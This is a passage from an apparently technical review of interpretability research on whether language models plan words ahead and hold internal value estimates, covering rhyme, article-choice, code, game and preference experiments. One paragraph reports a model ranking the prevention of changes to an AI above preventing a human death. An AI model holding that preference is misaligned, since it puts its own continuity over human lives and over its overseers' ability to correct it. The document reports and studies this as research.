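Neither condition requires a model to compare alternatives. Lindsey and colleagues go further in interpreting the couplet and see the presence of both "rabbit" and "habit" as a sign of planning, because the model considers more than one ending and an intervention can change which one it uses.

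The model would be searching only if it worked out something about the line each ending requires and used that to choose between the endings. The Sokoban network comes closer to this, because it extends several routes and drops those that run into walls. The graph for the couplet shows two possible endings but no partial line leading to either. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to "habit", which shows that it had an alternative available but not that it compared the two. The graph doesn't rule out a comparison, though, because transcoders can leave out intermediate steps.

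Value-guided choice would require only that the strength of each candidate reflect how well a line ending in that word was likely to turn out, without the model having to simulate either line. "Rabbit" suits a poem about a carrot, so the model's preference for it would fit this explanation. It would also fit a simpler one, in which "rabbit" is stronger just because it is associated with both the sound of "grab it" and carrots. Having two candidates at once is not unusual, since a language model gives many words some probability every time it predicts a token.

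An experiment could separate these explanations by making the strongly associated word a bad choice. For instance, if the prompt asked for a couplet that named no animals, "rabbit" would still match the sound and the subject but would break the rule. If "habit" became the stronger candidate at the line break, simple association with the sound and the carrot could not explain the choice. The model might still have learned to suppress animal words whenever a prompt forbids them, so the experiment would also need rules that no such shortcut could satisfy.

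For now, the couplet is good evidence that Haiku can choose an ending in advance and write towards it. How it chooses is unknown, and one association outweighing another would be enough to explain the result.

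## Tests of planned words in open models

Anyone can download an open model's weights and repeat an intervention on it, so several groups have looked for planned words in models other than Claude. One study calls implicit planning universal, while another finds that in small models the line break, where Haiku represented "rabbit", has no effect on the rhyme. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers changed and what they counted as planning. These differences are easiest to see when the plan concerns only the word after next.

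### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The earlier sentence about someone who handles financial records comes from their set of 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Each description leads to a noun, but the model has to write "a" or "an" first. Since 353 of the nouns take "a", a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore scored "a" and "an" separately.

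All five models got "a" right in more than 80% of cases. The two smallest never wrote "an", the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes did, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got it right in more than 80% of cases. A second task gave similar results. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is" and then "1". Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" correctly, but smaller ones often wrote "there are 1 dog". The smaller models could do the subtraction, but the answer didn't influence the verb.

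To test whether the noun determines the article, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that represented the noun and were active just before the article. When they removed these features in sentences the model had got right, "an" became less probable. Multiplying the features by five in sentences the model had got wrong made "an" much more probable. Neither change had much effect on "a", presumably because "a" is the default. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

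Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so their noun features can affect the choice of article. But these models often fail to activate the noun features in time. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer noun features were active than when they correctly wrote "an".

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, just because the two patterns happen to be similar. When they boosted the noun features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of the effect passes through other features, including some that promote the article. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that is a less likely explanation for "is 1 dog".

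These results are good evidence of backward planning across one word, but the models do it inconsistently. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model got more than 60% of the feminine articles right. The models had few noun features, and changing them made little difference. In Chinese, a measure word goes between a number and a noun, and the right one depends on the noun. Swapping the noun features between ten sentences produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

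Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a broader conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method is steering, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's activations as it runs. To steer from "elephant" to "whale", they recorded the activations at one token in questions with each answer and used the difference between the averages:

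h → h + 1.5 × (average for "whale" − average for "elephant")

They applied this at a single token and layer, choosing the combination with the largest effect. This token was usually the last word of the question. In all 23 models, steering made the new noun more common and shifted the choice of article to match it.

Maar and colleagues' result is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that small Qwen3 models fail to write "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model chose the right article unaided. Maar and colleagues used questions that small models answer easily, included two examples with correct articles, and measured whether an intervention could shift the model's choice.

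The push may also contain the article itself. Questions answered by "elephant" also call for "an", so the difference between the averages can contain both. Maar and colleagues' test of verbs shows the problem. They asked Gemma3 27B questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. Steering from "1" towards "3" changed the verb in 53% of cases but never the number, so the push seems to have contained only the verb.

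Steering from "3" towards "1" changed the number 9% of the time overall, but for the question about keys it led to "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" themselves, the model never continued with "1", so the steering must also have carried some information about the number. Hanna and Ameisen's results are better evidence that the noun drives the article, because they changed features chosen for the noun.

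### Redirecting a rhyme

Couplets test planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 985 first lines on 43 topics and had them complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels, as in "craze" and "page", counted as a rhyme.

They traced how the larger models produce these rhymes and found that most of the computation happens near the end of the second line. The models show little sign of a plan when they start that line. Later, features that detect an approaching line ending become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. The models then bring the rhyming sound forward and pick a word that fits.

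Interventions support this account. Boosting the features for an approaching line ending made models produce rhymes more than two tokens early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing these features in couplets that had originally rhymed reduced the rhyme rate to below 20% in all but the smallest model.

Next, they tried to change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added the features for another couplet's sound at seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed more than they would from random sampling alone.

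A changed line has not necessarily prepared for its new ending, though. Hanna and Ameisen therefore removed the last word from both the steered and the original second lines, and had the model supply it again:

| Second line | Steering while the model supplies the last word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written with steering | On | New rhyme, about as often as with the original line |
| Original | On | New rhyme, about as often as with the steered line |
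| Written with steering | Off | Original rhyme, nearly 60% |
| Original | Off | Original rhyme, nearly 100% |

If the steered words had led up to the new rhyme, the first case should have produced it more often than the second. In the larger models, the results lean only slightly that way. The figure of nearly 100% is inflated because the researchers used only couplets that the model had originally rhymed. They conclude that these models plan rhymes forward but show little backward planning.

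Maar and colleagues used ten families of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight" or "-ake", with 85 first lines per family to calculate the steering directions and 20 to test them. They generated 1,000 couplets for each test. In almost every model, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. For example, Gemma2 9B originally followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

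Maar and colleagues test backward planning by showing the model only the second line, without its last word, so it has no first line to rhyme with. If it still supplies a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must favour that ending. All 23 models passed. For lines written under steering, the models supplied a word from the new family about as often as they supplied one from the original family for ordinary lines. On this basis, Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present even in models with one billion parameters.

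Chance here means how often the model supplied words from the other families. Topic could raise the score above chance without any planning. A first line about darkness tends to lead to a second line about darkness, which may suggest "night" even if the model hadn't chosen a rhyme. The steered lines partly control for this because the first line stays the same while the target rhyme changes. But a direction averaged over lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" may carry a theme as well as a sound, and "golden light" fits both the theme and the sound.

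Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of planning a few words ahead. In a minority of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active shortly before the word appeared, often in a set phrase such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while models continued fragments of children's stories. This changed one continuation from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night", and activating the feature for "dream" often led to "recurring dream". Even in the largest model, only about 10% of continuations contained the target word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

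### Where models keep the rhyme

In Haiku's couplet, changing the planned word worked only at the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. They also found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets, it was consistently active at the line break after the first line, where a rhyme was still to come, but not after the second. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responded to the rhyming words but not to the line break.

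In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information forward. Maar and colleagues ran the model without steering but replaced these heads' outputs with those from a steered run. In four couplets, this recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the original and the new continuation. The heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they affect the output mainly near the end of the second line. This resembles the late retrieval in Qwen3.

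Ma and Rui distinguished what a model stores at the line break from what it uses. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. First they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from activations at different tokens, and tested the probes on another 200.

They also ran a control on ordinary text to check whether the activations always reveal words as far ahead as the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average. There, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than a baseline based only on token frequency. The probes on couplets did far better, so the models store information about a later word when the task requires it.

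Larger models stored more of this information at the line break. Ma and Rui compared probes at the line break with probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest advantage for the line-break probes rose from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models showed no clear advantage, but the largest model in each family did.

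To test whether models use this information, they paired first lines with different endings, such as "bliss" and "joy", and swapped activations from one run into the other. A typical success at the last word made a line about children laughing in bliss end with "became a toy". When they swapped the activations in every layer at once, the new rhyme appeared at these rates:

| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
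|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the line break clearly mattered. Single-layer swaps at the last word worked in early layers but lost most of their effect around layer 30, while those at the line break became effective and peaked at a rate of 0.63 in layer 33. Steering showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

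Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copy most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Changing only what these heads copy from the last word produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Making the same change to randomly chosen heads had no effect.

These rates come from only five pairs of first lines. At the best layer, the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs, but that variation is too small to explain the contrast with the other models. Gemma-3-27B can also get the rhyme from the last word, not only from the line break. When Maar and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the line break, it could still rhyme. Rhyming collapsed only when they blocked attention to the last word as well.

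### The line break in small models

The first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported replicating the Haiku result in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, the last two lines of a poem were "She wandered in the dark about" and "And found a hidden passage", with the next word missing. Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and injected a feature for "around", at one token position at a time. Intervening at almost any position left the probability of "around" near 5 in 100 million, but intervening at one position raised it to 46%.

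That position was the final token of the prompt, right before the missing word, whereas in Haiku it was the line break. An intervention right before a word can change that word whether or not the model planned it. A correction published in July 2026 acknowledged the difference in position and reported that the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in either model.

Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026) reports the fuller tests, on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The injected rhyme had a detectable effect at some position in 247 of 444 combinations of prompt and rhyme, and in all 247 the effect was greatest at the final token. Random features had a far smaller effect, but it also peaked at the final token, so the location of the peak is weak evidence about planning.

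Those prompts included all of the line except its last word, so the model had nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore repeated the experiment with prompts that stopped at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but the line's ending did not change to rhyme with it. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word and still ends in the original sound.

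The features might have been the wrong ones, since Jacopin chose them for the words they promote, while Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing backwards from a finished line. The last test avoids this problem by using no features. It copies all the activations at the line break from one poem to another that is identical up to that point except for one rhyming word. In Gemma 2 2B, the new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so the model stored something about the rhyming word there without using it to choose the rhyme.

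This is strong evidence against a planning site at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, and it agrees with Maar and colleagues, who could not steer that model effectively there. It doesn't rule out an effect at the last word of the first line, which Jacopin left unchanged in this test.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had already given Gemma 2 2B the line about the carrot. The model completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They searched the features that contributed to each word and found none that represented "habit" early and shaped the words leading up to it. Features for sounds and for compulsion combined only at the final word. By their criteria the model improvised, but this result comes from a single couplet.

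### Planning in computer code

The same model did appear to plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning if it promotes a token that the model will write later, and if suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the later token from the output. They exclude cases where the later token already appears in the prompt or where suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

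In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. Python counts from zero, so the correct code refers to that item as 1. After naming the list, the model wrote a comma, which leaves room for a sorting instruction. A feature promoting "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the code failed.

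Nainani and colleagues applied the test to 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and the other 36 fell into neither group. The base version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The planning tasks may simply have been harder. In one of the failures, though, the base model had features for both a token in the correct formula and a competing token in a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong token's features restored the correct formula. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning refines existing plans and doesn't create the ability to plan.

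Some of these features may represent the task rather than a plan for solving it. The instruction to sort by the second item already implies the number 1 without containing the digit. In another task, the earliest relevant feature was active at the word "find" in the problem statement, long before the model began writing the formula. Suppressing such a feature might make the model lose part of the instructions, which would also change the next token, the tokens in between and the answer.

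### Why the results disagree

The studies changed different things in different places:

| Study | Models | Change and location | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen, articles | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Noun features, just before the article | Noun influences "an"; reliable only in the largest model |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Same | Rhyme features, end of first line | New rhyme about 40% of the time in larger models; little preparation |
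| Maar and colleagues, questions | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Average difference between answers, usually last word of question | Noun and article shift in all models |
| Maar and colleagues, couplets | Same | Average difference between rhymes, last word or line break | Last word works in all; line break mainly in two Gemma sizes |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | All activations, last word or line break | Line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B |
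| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Features for a later token, any earlier position | Improvised rhyme; planning in 13 of 60 code tasks |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Rhyme-word features, each token; all activations, line break (one model) | Line break does not control the rhyme |

Changing the last word of the first line may alter a model's representation of that word rather than a plan for the rhyme. If someone replaces "brick" with "rain" in the prompt, even a model that improvises will rhyme with "rain", because it looks up the word when it needs a rhyme. Steering in the early layers is close to replacing the word, since the activations there still mostly represent the word itself. Several of Ma and Rui's example swaps succeeded in the first three layers. This result shows that the model uses the last word to find its rhyme, which it must do whether or not it plans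 ahead.

The line break is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved any information about sound there. But that information could still be a copy that the model uses only at the end of the next line, so the words in between need checking too.

The two main tests of those words set very different standards. Qwen3 wrote a line to rhyme with "light" that ends "lost in endless, silent night". Without the first line, "night" would still be a good guess for the last word, so the line would probably pass Maar and colleagues' test. That test can't distinguish a plan for the whole line from one for the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison is harder to pass. Their model keeps the first line and is steered towards the new rhyme in both cases, so it can often find a suitable word even after a line that didn't prepare for it. Their test could therefore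 miss weak preparation. Both results would fit a model that usually looks up the sound late and sets up the rhyme over a few words.

Size accounts for some of the remaining differences. Larger models choose articles better and store more information about the rhyme at the line break. But Llama-3.1-70B does not use that information, while an intervention at the line break can redirect the much smaller Gemma2 9B. Gemma models also treat a comma and a line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them, but this can't be the whole explanation either, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and do not use the line break.

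Comparing models is also difficult because, as Jacopin points out, the average-difference directions vary greatly in length, from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying them all by 1.5 may therefore push some models much harder than others. Part of that range may just reflect larger activations in some models, but steering rates are still an uncertain measure of which model plans more.

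The kind of information a model stores may matter as much as where it is stored. Most of these experiments switched a model from one rhyming sound to another, whereas Haiku's features represented particular words. A rhyming sound gives a model little guidance in choosing the words before the rhyme. A model can lead up to "rabbit" with a comparison to a hungry animal, but there is no obvious way to lead up to every word that rhymes with "rabbit". Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between "night" and "light", two words that rhyme, by intervening at the line break after a single first line. This shifted the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

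Gemma3 27B is therefore the closest open counterpart to Haiku. Two groups found that its line break influences the rhyme, and sometimes can influence which particular word is used. But the single-word experiment measured only how the line ended, so it is unknown whether the words before "night" or "light" changed to suit the new ending.

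## Value estimates inside language models

The couplet experiments did not show how a model chooses between "rabbit" and "habit". If the model chooses by value, its activations should contain an estimate of how well each option would turn out. Researchers have looked for such estimates mainly in models that are playing games, solving mathematics problems or answering questions about preferences.

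A signal in the activations counts as an internal value if it meets three conditions:

1. **Tracking:** it rises and falls with how well things are going for some goal.
2. **Goal dependence:** it changes when the goal changes, even if the situation stays the same.
3. **Influence:** altering it alters what the model chooses.

The probability of the next token fails the tracking condition, because a model that makes an early mistake in a long sum may be almost certain of every later digit even though the answer will be wrong. A value network that researchers train separately and attach to a model, like the one Hong and colleagues used to guide GPT-4, is not internal. A probe that predicts success is also trained from outside the model, so without an intervention it cannot show that the information it detects influences what the model does.

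### Temporal-difference errors in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, for the error signal that drives value learning. They described a simple game in the model's prompt. In each episode, the model first goes left to an apple or right to an orange, earning no points for either, and then goes left or right again to receive points. It can learn only from the earlier episodes in the prompt.

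This temporal-difference error is the bracketed part of the learning rule used at the fork, written here for the value of an action:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose an agent values going left at 5 and has learned that the best choice at the apple is worth 9. With the discount of 0.99 and learning rate of 0.1 that Demircan and colleagues used, going left produces an error of 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 5 = 3.91, and the value of going left rises from 5 to 5.39. The error is large even though the agent received no points for the move, so a feature that tracks the error must respond to expected future rewards as well as immediate ones.

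Llama often found the best strategy, while the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. A simulated agent that learns long-run values fitted Llama's choices better than one that values only immediate points, and far better than one that repeats past choices.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the simulated agent's errors. It also jumped when the researchers changed the points or the effects of the moves partway through a game. When they set this feature to zero before each choice, Llama scored significantly worse and behaved less like the simulated agent. Removing the feature least correlated with the errors did not make Llama behave less like the agent. Setting the error feature to a negative value weakened the traces of values and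 errors in later layers.

In another task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 simulated agents as they learned to cross a 5-by-5 grid. Removing four error features made its predictions significantly worse, while removing control features had little effect. The values here belong to the agents in the text, and a model can represent how well things are going for an agent without sharing that agent's goal.

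The last task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 connected points and predicted the next one. Its features matched a successor representation (a correlation of 0.62) better than a table of one-step transitions (0.49). Removing one error feature lowered its accuracy from 24.3%, close to the maximum possible 25%, to 18.9%. Such error signals can therefore help with ordinary prediction, which may be why a model trained on text has them. Finding one is not enough to show that a model has a goal.

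The apple-and-orange game gives good evidence of tracking and some evidence of influence. Removing the feature shows that Llama relies on it to play well, but doesn't show that raising the value of "left" would make Llama go left. Goal dependence is only partly established, because the experiment changed where the points were but not the goal of collecting them. The feature was also chosen as the best match among more than 16,000 per layer. The correlation is too high to be a coincidence, but a feature for surprising events in general might match the errors about as well.

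### Predicting whether an attempt will succeed

For most tasks, the natural measure of value is the chance that the current attempt will end in a correct answer. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B as the models first processed a problem, before they wrote any reasoning, and found information about whether that reasoning would succeed. Like the earlier probes on whole answers, these may have detected only how hard the problem was.

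Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, compared such predictions with simpler ones. They trained a small network to predict success from the activations, then removed its least important inputs. Less than 1% of the numbers in a layer's activations were enough to keep its accuracy, and they called these "value neurons". They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. The averages cover four models on mathematics and science questions, before the models began to answer:

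| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on all activations | 0.60 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.52 |
| Probability of the next token | 0.48 |

The last row supports distinguishing value from next-token probability, which had no predictive power here. But question length predicted nearly as well as the value neurons, and better for one of the four models, so much of the early signal may reflect difficulty. By the end of an answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

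The researchers also set 1% of the numbers in a single layer to zero in a 7-billion-parameter model that normally solved 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Averaged over four layers, each tested separately, accuracy fell to 20.3% when they removed value neurons and to 74.6% when they removed random ones. In the layer they tested further, accuracy fell sharply on reasoning tasks but little or not at all on factual questions. These results do not establish that the value estimates influence the model's choices, because the model would also fail if these neurons were necessary for the calculations themselves. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations. No one raised the estimated value of one option to see whether the model would choose it.

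They also trained a probe to predict how much each paragraph of reasoning had raised or lowered the chance of success. When a separate program used this probe to pick the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step, three models solved 72.3% of problems on average, compared with 66.1% for a random pick. The information is therefore useful for choosing between paragraphs, although the program made the choice here rather than the models themselves.

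Progress is another separate quantity, since a model can be nearly finished with an attempt that will fail. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes were used to identify which portion of its reasoning a model had reached. The best probe was correct 35.9% of the time on familiar kinds of problems and 21.2% of the time on unfamiliar ones.

### A signal for being on the right track

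Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a signal that affects what a model does next. They used conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Once the player has worked out the rule, its next paragraph has a clear turning point at the token that satisfies the rule. They ran Qwen3-8B on 300 such conversations and defined the value axis as the direction from the model's average activations before that token to its average activations after it.

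The axis separated tokens before and after the turning point with an AUC above 0.95 on rules that were not used to build it. Outside the game, on competition mathematics problems, activations lay further along the axis when the model would go on to call its answer correct, and they dropped just before it abandoned an approach. They were also higher for correct code than for corrupted code, although the difference was smaller for realistic bugs than for shuffled lines.

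Pushing the activations towards high value made the model less likely to backtrack and more likely to say that its answer would be correct. Pushing them the other way had the opposite effects. When the researchers asked whether the answer was incorrect, pushing towards high value made the model less likely to say "yes", so the effect was not just a general bias towards "yes".

To change the goal, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick a preferred word from lists. The preferred word scored highest on the axis 21% of the time before this training, which is about chance, and 36.2% of the time afterwards. Training copies to avoid a word had a smaller, opposite effect. The preference also affected unrelated work. When a copy used its preferred word to name variables in a program, it wrote fewer comments, as it did when the researchers pushed it towards high value. An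 accurate estimate of whether a program will work should not depend on its variable names.

The value axis thus meets all three conditions to some degree, but the choice it influences is whether the model carries on or changes course. Raising the value of one option in the prompt did not make the model pick that option more often. The axis also tracks the model's confidence more clearly than its success, and nearly all the experiments used a single small model.

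### Values for particular actions

Value-guided choice needs a separate estimate for each available action. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for these estimates in two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In one task, the model crossed a 5-by-5 grid, seeing only the neighbouring squares. The researchers defined the value of a move by the length of the shortest remaining path on the part of the map seen so far. In the other task, WebShop, the model shopped on a simulated website. The researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that click and averaging the final rewards.

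Linear probes could rank the actions in both tasks. In the grid, they did well even where a known wall made a detour necessary, so they were not just measuring straight-line distance to the goal. In WebShop, they ordered about 80% of product pairs correctly. The models themselves often chose a worse action than the probes did:

| Task | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
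| Grid | 34.2% to 58.3% of decisions | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| WebShop | 39.8% to 43.9% | 8.3% to 12.7% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the values without reliably using them. The models may instead represent only the facts from which a probe can work out the values. The known part of the map is easy to read from the activations, and the probes were trained on the correct rankings. A matching probe trained on the map itself, like the control in the Sokoban study, would have been a stricter comparison than the straight-line rule.

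Pushing the activations along the probe's own direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the choice. The researchers then tried a direction based on how activations naturally vary with value. In the grid, they compared pairs of situations that differed only in whether one square was blocked. From these they fitted a matrix B that converts a change in the action values, Δv, into a typical change in activations:

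Δh ≈ BΔv

Adding such changes in late layers shifted the models' preferences more consistently than random changes of the same size. When the probe picked the better action and this method pushed the model towards it, the smallest model's success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30%. The other two models' rates rose by 6 and 9 percentage points, a small gain on 100 maps. Average rewards in WebShop, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.03 to 0.09. Some of the improvement in the grid may have come from the program also replacing moves into known walls with the valid move that the probe rated highest.

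These results show that steering can move a model towards higher-value actions. They are weaker evidence that the model normally chooses actions by their value, since the probe determined where to steer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar gap between beliefs and actions. Changing a model's internal beliefs about an opponent's strategy moved its play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials in repeated games, but beliefs had only a weak effect on actions across the games studied.

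### Preferences between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models have stable values that apply across many situations. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500, and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, repeated the questions, and fitted a utility to every outcome. Each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

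P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

If the preferences are inconsistent, no set of utilities will fit them well. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1%. Linear probes could predict the utilities from the activations, and in larger models the predicted utilities explained the choices almost as well as the fitted ones did. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

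One experiment comes closer to showing a value function. It used situations that could lead to a good or a bad ending. For example, one situation might have a 70% chance of the good ending and another a 20% chance. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the situations should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better, and the fit was worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work made a promotion less likely. The models therefore seem to value some things for what they lead to, at least when asked.

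Critics doubt that such preferences belong to the model as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities barely changed when they translated or rephrased the questions, relabelled the options or added unrelated software logs. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the task. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

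The order of outcomes stayed broadly the same across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts.

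This undermines some of the most striking claims in *Utility Engineering*, including that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. However, the studies calculate exchange rates differently, so the factor of 2.47 does not apply directly to numbers of lives. Trhlik and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a new context changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects.

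*Utility Engineering* did not test whether altering the utilities in the activations changes the model's choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) provides a more direct test, using a direction in Gemma-3-27B's activations associated with the tasks the model prefers. Adding this direction to the activations for one task's description and subtracting it from those for another's raised the chance of choosing the first task to about 99%. Swapping the signs lowered it to about 1%, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. A related post, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports that probes on the same model tracked changes in preference when new instructions or an assigned persona caused them, although steering had only a weak effect in those experiments.

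Unlike the value axis, the preference direction therefore determines which option the model picks. But it represents how attractive a task is before the model begins it, and nobody has shown that it tracks how well the task is going.

### From a goal to particular words

Measured against the three conditions, the evidence is uneven:

| Study | Tracks how well things are going | Changes with the goal | Changes choices |
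|---|---|---|---|
| Demircan and colleagues, game | Yes | Partly: rewards changed, the aim did not | Yes, play worsens without the feature |
| Xu and colleagues | Weakly before the answer, better by its end | Not tested | Unclear, because removal damages reasoning |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, especially confidence | Yes, modestly, after training | Whether to continue, not which option to pick |
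| Luo and colleagues | Yes, for each action | Partly: shopping requests differ between tasks | Inconsistently with the probe's direction, better with the fitted one |
| Mazeika and colleagues | No, ranks outcomes | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* | Not shown | Yes, with instructions and personas | Yes, almost completely |

None of these studies shows a model turning an abstract goal into values for particular words. The grid and WebShop studies come closest, but their actions are moves and clicks, and their goals are concrete. In the word-preference experiment, the values applied to words, but the only goal was to say the word. In persuasive writing, by contrast, a word's value depends on everything it might lead to.

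Researchers could give a model the same unfinished appeal twice, once with instructions to encourage a donation and once with instructions to discourage it. For each of two possible next words, they could sample many continuations and measure how often those continuations achieved the goal, as Luo and colleagues did for clicks. They could then look for a signal inside the model that ranks the two words in opposite orders under the two instructions, and reverse it to see whether the model switches words.

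The word probabilities would probably change with the instructions even if the model only imitated people, because people write differently when they want different things. Imitation and value-guided choice would produce different words only where the usual word is not the most effective one, as with the common and the rare chess move.

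## Unwritten reasoning steps and hidden goals

When a model plans a rhyme, it plans a single word. To write towards a distant goal, such as winning a donation, it would also have to represent the goal in its activations and work out intermediate steps without writing them down. Researchers have found good evidence that models can work through short chains of unwritten steps. The evidence on goals comes mostly from models that researchers deliberately trained to have them.

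### A fact in two steps

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It could also skip Texas if it had learned from its training text that "Austin" often follows "Dallas" and "capital" when they appear together.

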